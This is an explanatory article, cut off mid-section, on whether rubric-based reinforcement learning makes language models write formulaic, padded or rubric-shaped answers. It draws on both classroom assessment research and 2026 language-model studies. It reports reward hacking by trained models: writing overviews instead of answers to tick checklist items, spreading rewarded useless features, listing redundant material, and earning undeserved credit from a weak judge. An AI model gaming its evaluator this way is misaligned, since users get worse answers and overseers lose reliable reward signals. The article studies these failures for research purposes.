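# Does Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning Make Language Models Write to a Formula?

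## How a rubric becomes a reward, and what "formulaic" means

Rubric-based reinforcement learning is a method of training language models. A model writes several answers to a prompt, a second model checks each answer against a written list of criteria, called a rubric, and training then makes the first model more likely to write answers like those that met more of the criteria. The word comes from schools, where a rubric sets out what earns points in an essay, and Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the rubrics now used for language models back to educational measurement. Teachers have long complained that students taught to a scoring rubric write formulaic essays, with every expected part in its expected place and little else. Readers now make much the same complaint about language models. Some researchers think rubrics are the cause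 here too. Others use rubrics to get rid of formulaic prose, and a third group attributes the sameness to stages of training that don't use rubrics.

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of it. Developers then train it to answer questions, a stage called post-training. Part of this stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer gets a number (the reward), and the model shifts toward answers with higher rewards. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer and assign the reward. For medical advice or a letter of complaint, there is no answer key. The post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) dates the growth of rubrics to late 2024 and 2025, when developers wanted something nearly as firm as an answer key for such prompts. By August 2026, *Rubric Dropout*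 (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) described rubric-based reinforcement learning as a standard way to post-train models on these tasks.

### From verdicts to a number

The procedure starts with a prompt and a rubric, which can be generic (used for many prompts) or instance-specific (written for one). Lambert reprints a rubric of ten criteria for a prompt asking a museum curator to suggest five obscure artifacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. Five criteria mostly restate the request, requiring exactly five artifacts, different cultures and periods, and a note on the history of each. The other five cover clear organization, precision, engaging language, a lack of redundancy and a consistent format, and would fit almost any prompt. Yang and colleagues describe the same mixture in training data, where generic items such as "well-organized" recur across prompts.

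Next the policy, which is the model in training, writes its answers. A judge, usually another language model, reads each answer and returns a verdict on every criterion: 1 if the answer meets it, 0 if it does not. A weighted sum turns the verdicts into a single reward. In the notation of Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, the reward for an answer $\hat{y}$ to a prompt $x$ is

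$$r(x,\hat{y})=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

where $k$ is the number of criteria, $c_j$ the verdict on criterion $j$ and $w_j$ its weight. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so a prompt with twenty criteria counts for no more than a prompt with seven. Many rubrics also list faults. Gunjal and colleagues rephrase a fault as something to avoid, and an answer that avoids it earns the weight. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the fault a negative weight and credit its absolute value to answers free of the fault, which comes to the same thing.

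An invented example shows the arithmetic, using the weights Gunjal and colleagues assigned to their four categories of criteria. Someone writes that their basil has drooped overnight and the soil feels dry, and asks what to do. The short answer reads: "It's thirsty. Water it until water runs out of the bottom of the pot, and it should be standing again by tonight." The long answer opens with sympathy, explains why plants wilt, gives the same watering advice under a heading, discusses root rot, drafts and pests, lays out a weekly care routine and finally offers further help.

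| Criterion | Category | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to water the plant now | Essential | 1.0 | met | met |
| Advice to water until the pot drains | Important | 0.7 | met | met |
| Other possible causes of wilting | Optional | 0.3 | not met | met |
| A routine to prevent a repeat | Optional | 0.3 | not met | met |
| Concise wording | Optional | 0.3 | met | not met |
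| No advice to fertilize a wilted plant | Pitfall | 0.9 | met | met |
| **Reward** | | 3.5 | 2.9 / 3.5 = 0.83 | 3.2 / 3.5 = 0.91 |

Most people with a drooping plant would rather have the short answer. It scores lower, even though brevity is one of the criteria, because it meets only one optional criterion and the long answer meets two. How the points add up matters here as much as what the criteria are. The example is realistic in treating brevity as optional. Gunjal and colleagues' instructions to the models writing their rubrics list conciseness as an optional criterion, to include if brevity is valued.

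The reward still has to change the policy. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for training on mathematics. GRPO compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt. If a group of $G$ answers has rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

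Each training step makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The algorithm limits how much one step can change the model, and most versions add a penalty for drifting from a reference copy. The updated model then generates new answers, and the cycle repeats.

An answer's advantage depends only on how its reward compares with the others in its group. If the short basil answer is grouped with three long ones that each score 0.91, its advantage is −1.73 and each of theirs is +0.58. If it is grouped with three brief but useless answers that only suggest moving the pot into the shade, each scoring 0.34, its advantage is +1.73. The same text with the same reward is discouraged in the first group and reinforced equally strongly in the second, even though the reward gap was 0.09 in the first and 0.49 in the second, because dividing by the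 standard deviation removes the scale. Lambert treats this as a known bias of GRPO, in which groups whose rewards barely differ get more influence than the differences seem to warrant. For writing style, this means that one small optional criterion can strongly influence the policy once all the answers have the essentials right.

When every answer in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. This can be common late in training. *OPD Before RL* (2026), a study of how to prepare a model for rubric-based training, reports that for one model, all eight sampled answers earned full rubric credit in 41.2% of the prompt groups. In such groups, only another reward term, such as a length penalty, can distinguish a good answer from a bloated one.

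GRPO also gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer the same advantage, regardless of which sentence earned which verdict. A heading or stock opening that happens to appear alongside the rewarded facts therefore becomes more probable too. Over many groups, these effects should cancel out, unless the heading or opening appears with the facts more often than it would by chance.

### Rubrics as Rewards

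Two recipes from 2025 set the pattern for later work. In the first, Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts and had language models write a rubric for each prompt, using a reference answer. The models were told to write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt and averaged 7.5. One medical prompt is about how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The two most heavily weighted of its seven criteria require the dosing formula and a recommendation of about 150 milliequivalents. Lighter ones cover the worked arithmetic, the patient's laboratory values and the reason for correcting only part of the deficit. All seven are presence-based, meaning that they check whether the answer includes something. Even the pitfall criterion penalizes an answer for not mentioning the risks of overcorrection.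 The rubric has no absence-based criteria, which require the answer to leave something out.

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It wrote 16 answers per prompt, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini judged them. Gunjal and colleagues scored the answers in two ways. In explicit aggregation, the judge gives a separate verdict on each criterion and the formula above combines them. In implicit aggregation, the judge sees all the criteria at once and returns one rating from 1 to 10, so it weighs the criteria itself. For comparison, they trained models on ratings from judges that had no rubric. One judge saw only the prompt and the answer, and the other also saw the reference answer.

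Implicit aggregation did best overall. Compared with ratings from the judge that saw neither rubric nor reference, it raised scores by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations that physicians wrote rubrics for, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of hard science questions. The advantage over the judge with a reference answer was small. In a separate experiment the researchers trained on part of HealthBench itself and tested on 1,000 other prompts from it:

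| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge with no rubric and no reference | 23.9% |
| Judge with reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, with reference answer | 35.9% |

The rubric's contents also mattered. Four generic criteria applied to every prompt, one of them conciseness, did worse than instance-specific rubrics. Cutting the rubrics down to their essential criteria lowered the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 34.9%, which suggests that the items labeled important or optional carry useful information. Removing the pitfall items changed nothing. The researchers suspect that a model asked to invent pitfalls seldom predicts the mistakes another model will make.

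None of these tests directly measures prose. HealthBench is a rubric benchmark, and GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models there just as it had in training, so an answer written to satisfy a rubric would do well on it. Layout matters little on GPQA-Diamond, where the task is to pick the right option, so the gain there indicates that the models learned something besides presentation. The experiment was not designed to test whether their answers also became more alike or longer than necessary.

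### Checklist feedback and the overview problem

The other recipe is similar but aims more at following instructions than at expert knowledge. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) turned 130,000 real user instructions into checklists of yes-or-no questions. They compared two ways of producing the checklists. In the direct method, a model writes a checklist from the instruction alone. In the candidate-based method, models of different sizes first attempt the task, and a larger model then lists the ways an attempt could fail, with an importance weight from 0 to 100 for each. When the researchers inspected the lists for 50 instructions themselves, they judged the candidate-based list better 56% of the time and the direct list better 38% of the time. They also rated the lists on four qualities, and the widest gap was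 in whether each item tested only one thing, where candidate-based lists scored 90 and direct lists 68. Training on candidate-based checklists also produced better models on two of the three benchmarks where they compared the methods, and about equal ones on the third.

Scoring takes more work than in Rubrics as Rewards. For each question on the checklist, a judge scores the answer from 0 to 100 a total of 25 times, and the scores are averaged to smooth out its inconsistency. If a program can check the question exactly, such as whether the sentence contains the word "dense", it also gives a score of 0 or 100, which is averaged with the judge's score. The total is a weighted average over the questions.

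The training step differs as well. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, list Rubrics as Rewards under GRPO and checklist feedback under direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers. Viswanathan and colleagues had the model write two answers to each instruction before training. They kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one checklist question and trained the model to favor the higher-scoring answer in each. Under GRPO, the judge scores new answers throughout training, so the policy has many more chances to find flawed answers that the judge scores highly.

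Checklist feedback improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version of the same small model already trained to follow instructions, on all five benchmarks tested. On InFoBench, which breaks complex instructions into separate requirements, the share satisfied rose from 78.1% to 84.1%. On FollowBench, the share of answers that satisfied every constraint rose from 71.4% to 75.3%. On Arena-Hard, a test of general usefulness, the win rate rose from 51.3% to 54.6%. None of the other sources of automatic feedback improved all five. Training with a leading reward model gave much better results on AlpacaEval, another general test, but worse results on FollowBench.

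In early experiments, Viswanathan and colleagues noticed that models trained to complete checklists sometimes produced a high-level overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. For example, a model asked for a curriculum might describe what a curriculum would contain. The researchers took this as a sign of reward hacking, which means raising the reward while moving away from what the reward was supposed to measure. A description can mention every item on a checklist with less effort than a full answer requires, and a lenient judge may give it credit.

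To fix this, they added the same "universal requirement" to every checklist, at the maximum weight of 100: the response should address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic information, and should match the tone the situation calls for. Earlier work on reward models that take written instructions had solved a similar problem in a similar way. The observation comes without a count, so readers can't tell how often the overviews appeared or how much the universal requirement reduced them. It does show that the failure can happen even when the policy never trains against a live judge, and that the method's developers thought it serious enough to change every checklist.

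### Three meanings of "formulaic"

A response that gives an overview instead of an answer is formulaic in one sense. The word has at least two other senses, and it is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

The most common complaint is about padding, such as restated questions, headings over single sentences, unnecessary warnings, and offers of further help. Padding is a property of a single answer. Word count is the simplest measure of it, but a poor one, because a longer answer may contain more substance. It is better to have people or models rate conciseness and relevance separately from overall quality, as Mahmoud and colleagues do, although model judges have a verbosity bias, a tendency to score long answers higher than their content deserves. *OPD Before RL* uses a more mechanical check, in which the judge must quote the passage that supports each verdict. The researchers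 withdraw credit when the quotation is missing, is only a heading, or asks for an answer without giving one. They built the procedure to catch reward hacking, but the credit lost in regrading is also a fair estimate of how much reward had gone to text without substance.

In a second sense, an answer is formulaic when it is rubric-shaped, meaning that its contents and order come more from what the rubric rewards than from what the reader needs. A paragraph that covers all seven criteria on the bicarbonate rubric in one sentence each, without padding, is rubric-shaped, but it may also be excellent if the rubric is a good one. To detect the cases where it is not, researchers can evaluate answers both with the rubric and through rubric-free judging, in which the judge compares whole answers without seeing any criteria. A trained model that wins with the rubric but loses in rubric-free judging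 has learned to satisfy the rubric at the reader's expense.

Mahmoud and colleagues supply another instrument, the self-internalization gap. They place the rubric in the policy's own instructions, sample ten answers for each prompt, and compute how probable the same policy finds those answers with the rubric in view and without it:

$$\Delta=\mathrm{mean}\left[\ell^{\text{prompt}}(o)-\ell^{\text{cond}}(o)\right]$$

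Here $o$ is a sampled answer, and $\ell$ is its average log-probability per token, given the prompt alone or the prompt with the rubric. The gap is normally negative. As it closes toward zero, the policy writes without the rubric much as it would with it. This is not necessarily bad. In the four training runs that Mahmoud and colleagues studied, the gap had correlations between 0.91 and 0.97 with the rubric scores given by a panel of three stronger judges, and they propose it as a signal for when to stop training. A closing gap shows that the policy has absorbed the rubric, but not whether the rubric was worth absorbing. A more direct test of the effect of rubric shape would be to train two copies of a model on the same prompts with differently composed rubrics, and to see whether each copy's headings and order of topics follow its rubric.

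The last sense is sameness across answers, or low output diversity, which can only be seen by comparing several answers. If a model answered every gardening question with one sentence of diagnosis and one of remedy, its answers would be neither padded nor especially rubric-shaped, but a regular user would soon find them formulaic. Researchers can sample many answers to one prompt, or to different prompts, and measure how many word sequences they share, how close they are in meaning, or how often they follow the same outline. These measures can disagree, because a model can vary its wording while keeping the same outline. Yang and colleagues use the entropy of the policy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. Low entropy means predictable text, but entropy also falls when a model assigns more probability to a correct fact, so it is more convincing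 when someone has also read the answers, as they did.

A researcher measuring any of these has to compare the rubric-trained model with the same model before rubric training. Lambert lists stock phrases such as "Certainly!", repetition and hedging among the common signs of over-optimization in early chat models, whose training relied on human preferences. A rubric-trained model that writes this way may have learned the habit from its rubrics, or may have had it before rubric training.

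## What happened when students were taught to scoring rubrics

Schools faced this attribution problem decades before language models were trained with rubrics. A student who writes to a formula may have learned it from the rubric, from the pressure of a high-stakes test, or from a template the teacher provided to help the class pass. The most vivid evidence comes from interviews and observations in classrooms where these influences were all present at once. Controlled studies separate the causes better, but they have mainly measured whether students' work scores higher.

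### The complaint from classrooms

Mabry (1999), in *Writing to the Rubric*, accepted that standardized scoring makes essay scores more reliable and helps officials compare schools. She objected that standardized writing is not good writing, which "demands individualized expression". A rubric written to produce agreement among scorers will tend to favor spelling and organization, because scorers agree about these more easily than about subtler qualities. In her view, the rubric also becomes one of the "agents of control" over what teachers teach.

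Alfie Kohn's *The Trouble with Rubrics* repeated the most damaging claim in Mabry's argument, that students who complied with the rubric got higher scores for "vacuous" writing. The finding comes from other researchers whom Mabry cited, so Kohn's readers get it third-hand. Mabry's own contribution was to explain how a rubric could have this effect. She was criticizing test-driven school reform as a whole and did not try to separate the rubric's share of the blame from the test's.

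Testing specialists have terms for what she described. Samuel Messick, a leading theorist of test validity, wrote about construct under-representation, in which a test covers only part of the skill (the "construct") it is supposed to measure. Construct narrowing is the effect on the classroom, where teachers and students concentrate on the part that earns points and neglect the rest.

The usual example is the five-paragraph theme, which has an introduction, three paragraphs that make one point each, and a conclusion. Education Week (2001) reported that many English teachers used the name as shorthand for dry, methodical writing. Some versions are much stricter. In *The Negative Impact of Testing Writing Skills* (2004), an opinion article from the educators' association ASCD, a teacher admits to prescribing a three-sentence introduction that restates the prompt and lists three points in order.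 Each body paragraph opens with a topic sentence, continues with four or five sentences of discussion, one of them compound, and ends by connecting back to the thesis. The teacher felt obliged to teach this because of a standardized writing test. It is unclear from the account how much of it the scoring rubric required and how much the teacher added to be safe.

George Hillocks, an English professor at the University of Chicago, tried to find out how common such teaching was. Hillocks (2002), in *The Testing Trap*, examined the writing tests of five American states, which he had chosen because the tests differed. He and his assistants spoke to more than 350 people, including teachers and administrators in six districts of each state, and read the scoring guides and teaching materials. A later article, *How State Assessments Lead to Vacuous Thinking and Writing* (Hillocks, 2003), gives the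 share who concentrated on the five-paragraph theme or a similar formula in four of the states:

| State | What students wrote for the test | Share teaching a formula |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | An essay in 40 minutes, on a prompt with no background information | 72% |
| Texas | An essay in up to a school day, on a prompt with no background information | Nearly 55% |
| Kentucky | A portfolio of several pieces, written over a year or more on topics the student chose | 6% |
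| New York | Four essays, three of them about texts supplied with the test | 5% |

In one district that taught the formula, a third-grade teacher had her students use "first, next, last" to make sure they wrote three body paragraphs. "We pound it, pound it, pound it!" she said. An elementary school principal said the faculty had discussed starting in kindergarten, by teaching children to say they had three reasons for something.

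Hillocks also looked at what the scoring guides rewarded. Texas teachers told him that elaboration was the most important criterion for passing at every grade. The state's definition was reasonable: ideas developed with specific details. As an example for teachers, the Texas Education Agency printed what it called a fully elaborated reason for opposing compulsory community service after high school. The student writes that a year away from school would make people forget what they had learned and hurt their grades, mentions paying $350 a month for a Nissan sports car and its insurance, and adds that some people have to help their parents with bills. Hillocks counted five supporting claims and one piece of evidence, the car. In a top-scoring essay on the same question, the student claims that a summer is too short for graduates to lose what they know, but offers as evidence how easily the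 student forgets things over the summer. The official comment praised the essay's "convincing evidence".

Teachers who read these examples could reasonably conclude that longer answers would earn more points. One supervisor told Hillocks that she walked around during the exam encouraging students to write more, without asking that the additions be good. Encouraging students this way was illegal in Texas.

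Hillocks shows convincingly that Texas officials gave high marks to thin arguments. His evidence about what students learned is weaker. The percentages come from interviews about teaching, and he did not collect comparable essays from different states to check whether students in Illinois wrote more alike than students in Kentucky. A reviewer for JALT, an association of language teachers in Japan, thought he might have oversimplified the influence of tests on teaching.

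Johnson, Thompson and colleagues (2003) studied that influence in more detail, but on a much smaller scale. For *Learning to teach the five-paragraph theme*, they followed one new teacher, Leigh, for more than a year, from her teacher training into her first job, using classroom observations, interviews and documents. Leigh taught her eighth graders the five-paragraph theme, which the state's writing test rewarded. Her school's administrators had played down the need to teach to the test, and the stronger pressure came from her colleagues in the English department and a community that expected passing scores. The formula therefore reached her students through other teachers as well as through the scoring criteria. One teacher can't show how often this happens, but her case is a reason to distinguish a state rubric from the template taught in its name.

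In *Assessment as learning*, Torrance (2007) made a similar complaint about post-secondary education and training. He argued that explicit objectives, assessment criteria and feedback can come to dominate learning, and called the result "criteria compliance". If he is right, telling students exactly what earns credit may be enough to cause narrowing, even without a state essay test. But he studied objectives, criteria and feedback together, so his study can't show how much the criteria contribute alone.

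### What raters do with a rubric

Students have a reason to write to a formula only if raters reward it. In March 2005, Les Perelman, a director of undergraduate writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), attended a conference panel on the new 25-minute essay in the SAT, the American college admissions test. The official criteria included focus, appropriate evidence, organization and precise language. *SAT Essay Test Rewards Length and Ignores Errors* (Winerip, 2005) reports that Perelman said longer essays seemed to get higher scores regardless of what students wrote. A panelist from the College Board, which runs the test, disagreed.

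Perelman told Connecticut Public (2005) that he realized he could score the sample essays before reading them, so he entered their word counts and scores into a spreadsheet. He eventually examined more than 50 published samples and told Salon (2005) that length alone would predict the score over 90 percent of the time.

The correlation is strong, but the sample is small and unusual. The College Board released these essays to show students and graders how scoring worked, and essays chosen as examples are probably clearer cases than most. Students with more to say also tend to write more in 25 minutes, so the correlation could be strong even if graders didn't reward length itself. Still, a student or teacher who studied the official samples would have had good reason to think that longer was better.

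Some experimental evidence also suggests that a rubric does not keep raters focused on content. In a 2010 study by Rezaei and Lovorn, participants graded a piece of writing once with a rubric and once without. Even with the rubric, the mechanics of the writing influenced them more than its content.

Humphry and Heldsinger (2014), in *Common Structural Design Features of Rubrics May Represent a Threat to Validity*, found a different problem in the rubric's layout. They studied a writing test in Western Australia in which about 87,000 pupils wrote stories and trained raters scored each story on nine criteria, including an overall judgment. Like most school rubrics, this one was a grid, and most criteria had the same 0-to-7 scale with a description for each level.

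The total scores clustered around 9, 18 and 27, which are the sums of nine 1s, nine 2s and nine 3s. About 55% of the pupils had at least seven identical scores out of nine. In one large high school, around 40% of the students scored within five points of one another on a 60-point scale. The same pupils' reading and mathematics scores did not cluster this way.

Humphry and Heldsinger first tested whether the clustering came from a halo effect, in which a rater forms one general impression of a story and repeats it for every criterion. They had 27 raters score 632 stories, with each rater scoring a single criterion and unaware of the other scores. The scores still clustered, so a halo effect could not be the main cause. They then found overlaps in the wording of the criteria. A story with "a beginning and a complication", the requirement for level 2 of one criterion, almost automatically contained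 "two or more connected ideas", the requirement for level 2 of another. Rewriting the descriptions to remove such overlaps reduced the clustering only modestly.

Finally, they abandoned the grid. A team compared about 100 stories and gave each criterion as many levels as they could tell apart, which was seven for vocabulary and three for paragraphing. When raters used the new rubric to score about 72,000 pupils, the clusters disappeared. They had appeared in each of the five years before the change and were absent for the three years after it. The redesign also replaced several of the criteria, so the grid may not have been the only cause, but the timing leaves little doubt that the old rubric caused the clustering. In a separate test, scores from the new rubric correlated at 0.92 with a ranking that judges produced by comparing stories in pairs.

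This study is the strongest evidence of a rubric distorting anything in schools, but the distortion was in the scores, not the prose. It still matters for teaching, because a student who gets nearly the same score for ideas, sentence control and punctuation learns little about which to work on. A better rubric fixed the problem, so the study is an argument against a common way of designing rubrics more than against using them.

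### The defense and the controlled studies

In *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*, Panadero and Jonsson (2020), who defend rubrics, extracted 93 passages of criticism from 27 publications and looked for the evidence behind each. With a few exceptions, they judged the evidence neither direct nor strong. Several critics relied on anecdotes or personal experience, and many assumed that rubrics are used only for high-stakes tests and final grades.

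*Revitalising rubrics*, by Campbell and Bokhove, summarizes the review's answers to the two criticisms most relevant to formulaic writing. On the narrowing of the curriculum, Panadero and Jonsson reply that high-stakes assessment can lead to teaching to the test, but they blame the stakes. On criteria compliance, they reply that most studies suggest the opposite, with students using rubrics to understand what teachers expect and to manage their own work. They also expect both problems to ease when rubrics are formative, so that students use them to improve work in progress. They suggest, among other things, removing parts of a rubric over the school year as students absorb the criteria.

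Weak evidence for a criticism does not show that the criticism is false. The best source of positive evidence is a meta-analysis, *Effects of Rubrics on Academic Performance, Self-Regulated Learning, and self-Efficacy* (Panadero, Jonsson and colleagues, 2023), which pooled experiments and quasi-experiments that compared students who used rubrics with a control group. It measured effects with Hedges' $g$, the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples.

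Across 21 studies of academic performance, the average effect was 0.57, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.31 to 0.83. Small studies tended to report larger effects, which can suggest that disappointing results went unpublished. Correcting for moderate publication bias lowered the average to 0.45, and correcting for severe bias lowered it to 0.33. The researchers consider moderate bias more likely. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.45 means the average student with a rubric outscores about two-thirds of the students without one. In the 12 studies that also allowed a comparison of how much each group improved, the effect was 0.38.

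The effect varied widely between studies. The confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average effect, while the prediction interval estimates what a teacher could expect in a new class. The prediction interval runs from −0.56 to 1.70. If the true effects follow a bell curve, the reported variance implies that roughly one in six is negative. Panadero and colleagues could not explain much of this variation. Neither the number of criteria nor the quality of the study made a significant difference to the main estimate. The effect was 0.76 in higher education and 0.20 in primary schools, but these estimates were too imprecise to establish a difference.

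More important here, studies also use rubrics to measure whether students have improved, which may strengthen the measured effect, as the researchers acknowledge. A student who learns from a rubric that an essay needs a counterargument and then writes a good one will score higher, but so will a student who adds a perfunctory one to earn the point, if the rater accepts it. The meta-analysis can't distinguish between these two cases and didn't include originality as an outcome, so its results are compatible with both real learning and compliance with the criteria.

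One of the cleaner experiments suggests that it is easier to teach students the criteria for good writing than to improve their writing. In *The Effects of Instructional Rubrics on Learning to Write*, eighth graders wrote three essays, and only the treatment group received a rubric for each. The rubric for the persuasive essay was more ambitious than the Texas guide, since its criteria included reasons against the writer's claim as well as reasons for it. By the end, students with rubrics could generally name more of the criteria for good writing, but they scored higher, on average, on only one of the three essays.

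The experiments also don't fully isolate the effect of the rubric, because every study in the meta-analysis combined it with self-assessment, peer assessment or both. In a follow-up review, *Using rubrics for formative purposes*, the same group (Jonsson, Panadero and colleagues, 2025) ranked the studies by effect size and looked for what the successful ones had in common. In those studies, teachers explained what the rubric meant and how to use it to improve a piece of work. Students wrote something, got feedback or assessed it themselves, and then revised it. The revision may have contributed to the higher scores.

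### Rubric, stakes or template

Panadero and Jonsson's argument that high stakes cause the narrowing is plausible, but it does not fully fit Hillocks' figures. He describes the stakes as high in Texas and low in Illinois, yet formulaic teaching was more common in Illinois. Teachers in both states were under pressure to raise their school's scores, so the comparison doesn't rule out high stakes as a cause. But it suggests that lowering a test's official consequences may not be enough to get rid of the formula.

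Rubrics alone don't easily explain these figures. Raters in New York and Kentucky also worked from scoring criteria, yet hardly any of the teachers there described teaching a formula. Those states differed from Illinois and Texas in what they asked students to do. New York supplied texts to write about and required evidence, and Kentucky gave students a year or more to develop their own topics. A student in Illinois had 40 minutes to argue about a question they might never have considered. The five-paragraph theme is a sensible way to organize an essay when the writer has little to say and little time, and it might well have become common in Illinois under any rubric that rewarded organization.

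Hillocks tried a different kind of scoring at a high school in suburban Chicago. Ninth graders spent five or six weeks learning to support claims with evidence and to answer objections. At the beginning and end of the year, they wrote about a security problem at a school or a shopping mall, using statistics and testimonials supplied with the test. Raters who did not know which essays came first scored them using Hillocks's guide, which focused on evidence, reasoning and rebuttals. Scores rose by an average of more than 1.2 standard deviations. In a letter typical of the top fifth, a student compares the growth in battery cases, from 40 to 107, with the slower growth in enrollment, considers whether more security would be worth the cost, and begins the last paragraph with "In conclusion".

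The school had no control group, and the guide scored exactly what the unit had taught, so the size of the gain is not a fair estimate of what better criteria can do. But the letter shows that students can write to a scoring guide and still produce a substantive argument. Susan Brookhart, a specialist in classroom assessment, makes a similar distinction between surface-level and substantive criteria. In Campbell and Bokhove's summary, her example of a surface-level criterion is "Write five paragraphs", and her example of a substantive one is "Write a compelling thesis".

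Mabry's argument helps to explain why substantive criteria are harder to score consistently. Two raters may well disagree about whether an essay's thesis is compelling, though they can easily agree on whether it has five paragraphs. Substantive criteria also take longer to apply. Hillocks admits that his raters needed more than the one minute per essay that commercial scoring companies claimed. A state with hundreds of thousands of essays to score therefore has good practical reasons to choose criteria that are quick to check, but those are the easiest for a student to satisfy with a formula.

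There is evidence from schools that students taught to rubrics improve on the qualities the rubrics score, and that formulaic teaching was widespread under two of the state tests. The evidence that the rubric itself causes formulaic writing is weaker. A proper experiment would give similar classes the same test with the same consequences, but withhold the rubric from half of them. Readers who had never seen the rubric would then judge how much the essays resembled one another and whether they had anything to say.

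## The case that rubric rewards produce rubric-shaped answers

With language models, researchers can run something close to the experiment that schools never did. They train a model against a rubric, then show its answers from before and after training to judges who have not seen the rubric. Several groups did this in 2026, and in most of their tests the judges preferred the answers from before training. The usual explanation concerns what people and models can write down in a list, and does not depend on any one rubric being bad.

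### What a rubric can list

A criterion is useful for training only if a judge can settle it without weighing the whole answer. For *AdvancedIF*, a Meta project on following complex instructions, He, Li and colleagues (2025) asked for criteria that a judge could easily verify separately. A judge can check for a dosage, a warning or a bulleted list this way, but usually not for good emphasis or a sense of what to leave out. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) sorted the criteria for chat prompts into five broad qualities, such as factual reliability and communication style, and found that the rubric for a single prompt covers between two and five of them. This count understates what rubrics miss, because the five qualities don't include any that no rubric mentions.

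Listing what an answer should include is also easier than listing what it should avoid. Someone writing a rubric for the drooping basil can predict that a good answer will mention water, but not every way an answer might ramble, mislead or bury the advice. Mahmoud and colleagues make this argument and measure the imbalance. They used a language model to classify all 12,956 criteria attached to 500 medical prompts in RubricHub, a large public collection of model-written rubrics. Presence-based criteria held 90.2% of the weight and absence-based criteria 8.6%. Nearly half of all the weight went to specific assertions, such as that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy. In HealthBench, whose rubrics physicians wrote, the split was 76.1% to 22.5%, so the imbalance is not limited to model-written rubrics.

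Instructions for writing rubrics can add to it. The prompt that Gunjal and colleagues gave their rubric-writing models requires every pitfall to begin with either "Does not mention" or "Recommends", so many pitfalls, like the one on the bicarbonate rubric, in effect require the answer to include something. The prompt also limits pitfalls to a weight of 1 or 2, against 5 for an essential item, although the fixed category weights in the basil example count pitfalls more heavily.

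Training then increases whatever earns reward, whether or not it helps the reader. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on ordinary rubric scores plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen useless feature. They tried four features (a set of particular words, a blessing, praise of the answer itself and a fixed format), each on instruction-following prompts and on health prompts. In six of the eight runs, the feature spread through the answers while the rubric score without the bonus stalled or fell. The model never picked up blessings on the instruction-following prompts or the fixed format on the health prompts, perhaps because it rarely produced them by chance.

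The earliest feature took hold around step 68 and the latest around step 478. Features tended to spread sooner if, early in training, they appeared in answers that also did the task well, as expected from GRPO's equal credit for every token. But ordinary rubrics contain no deliberate bonus, so these runs can't show how often a real rubric rewards a useless habit.

Finally, the argument holds that content listed in the rubric crowds out everything else. Xia and colleagues observed this while training Qwen3-4B on chat prompts from RubricHub. The total rubric score kept rising, but scores on the conciseness criteria steadily fell. In the samples they examined, the model met more criteria by listing irrelevant or redundant material. Conciseness fell even though the rubrics included it, because other criteria carried much more weight, as in the basil example.

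### Training against a weak judge

Scale AI, the company behind Rubrics as Rewards, published the fullest test of this argument in May 2026, and three of its researchers worked on both papers. Mahmoud and colleagues wanted to separate two ways a rubric reward can mislead. The judge may credit an answer for criteria the answer does not meet, or it may apply the rubric correctly when the rubric itself omits something important.

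They trained their main policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, separately on 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts, with rubrics from RubricHub and 16 sampled answers per prompt. In each field they did one run with a weak judge and one with a strong judge, and kept all other settings the same. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had used, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI. A panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the answers but never supplied a reward. On answers from the untrained policy, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on about 92% of criteria in both fields. The weak judge agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science, and most of its errors were undeserved credit.

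To see what the policy was learning, the researchers compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart and looked only at criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these that all three panel members reject:

$$E(t)=\frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N^{(t)}_{i,k}\,J^{(t)}_{i,k}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N^{(t)}_{i,k}}$$

Here $w_{i,k}$ is the weight of criterion $k$ for prompt $i$. $N$ is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion at checkpoint $t$ but not at the previous one, and $J$ is 1 if the panel unanimously judges that the answer does not meet it. If the judge newly credits 100 equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects 39, the rate is 39%.

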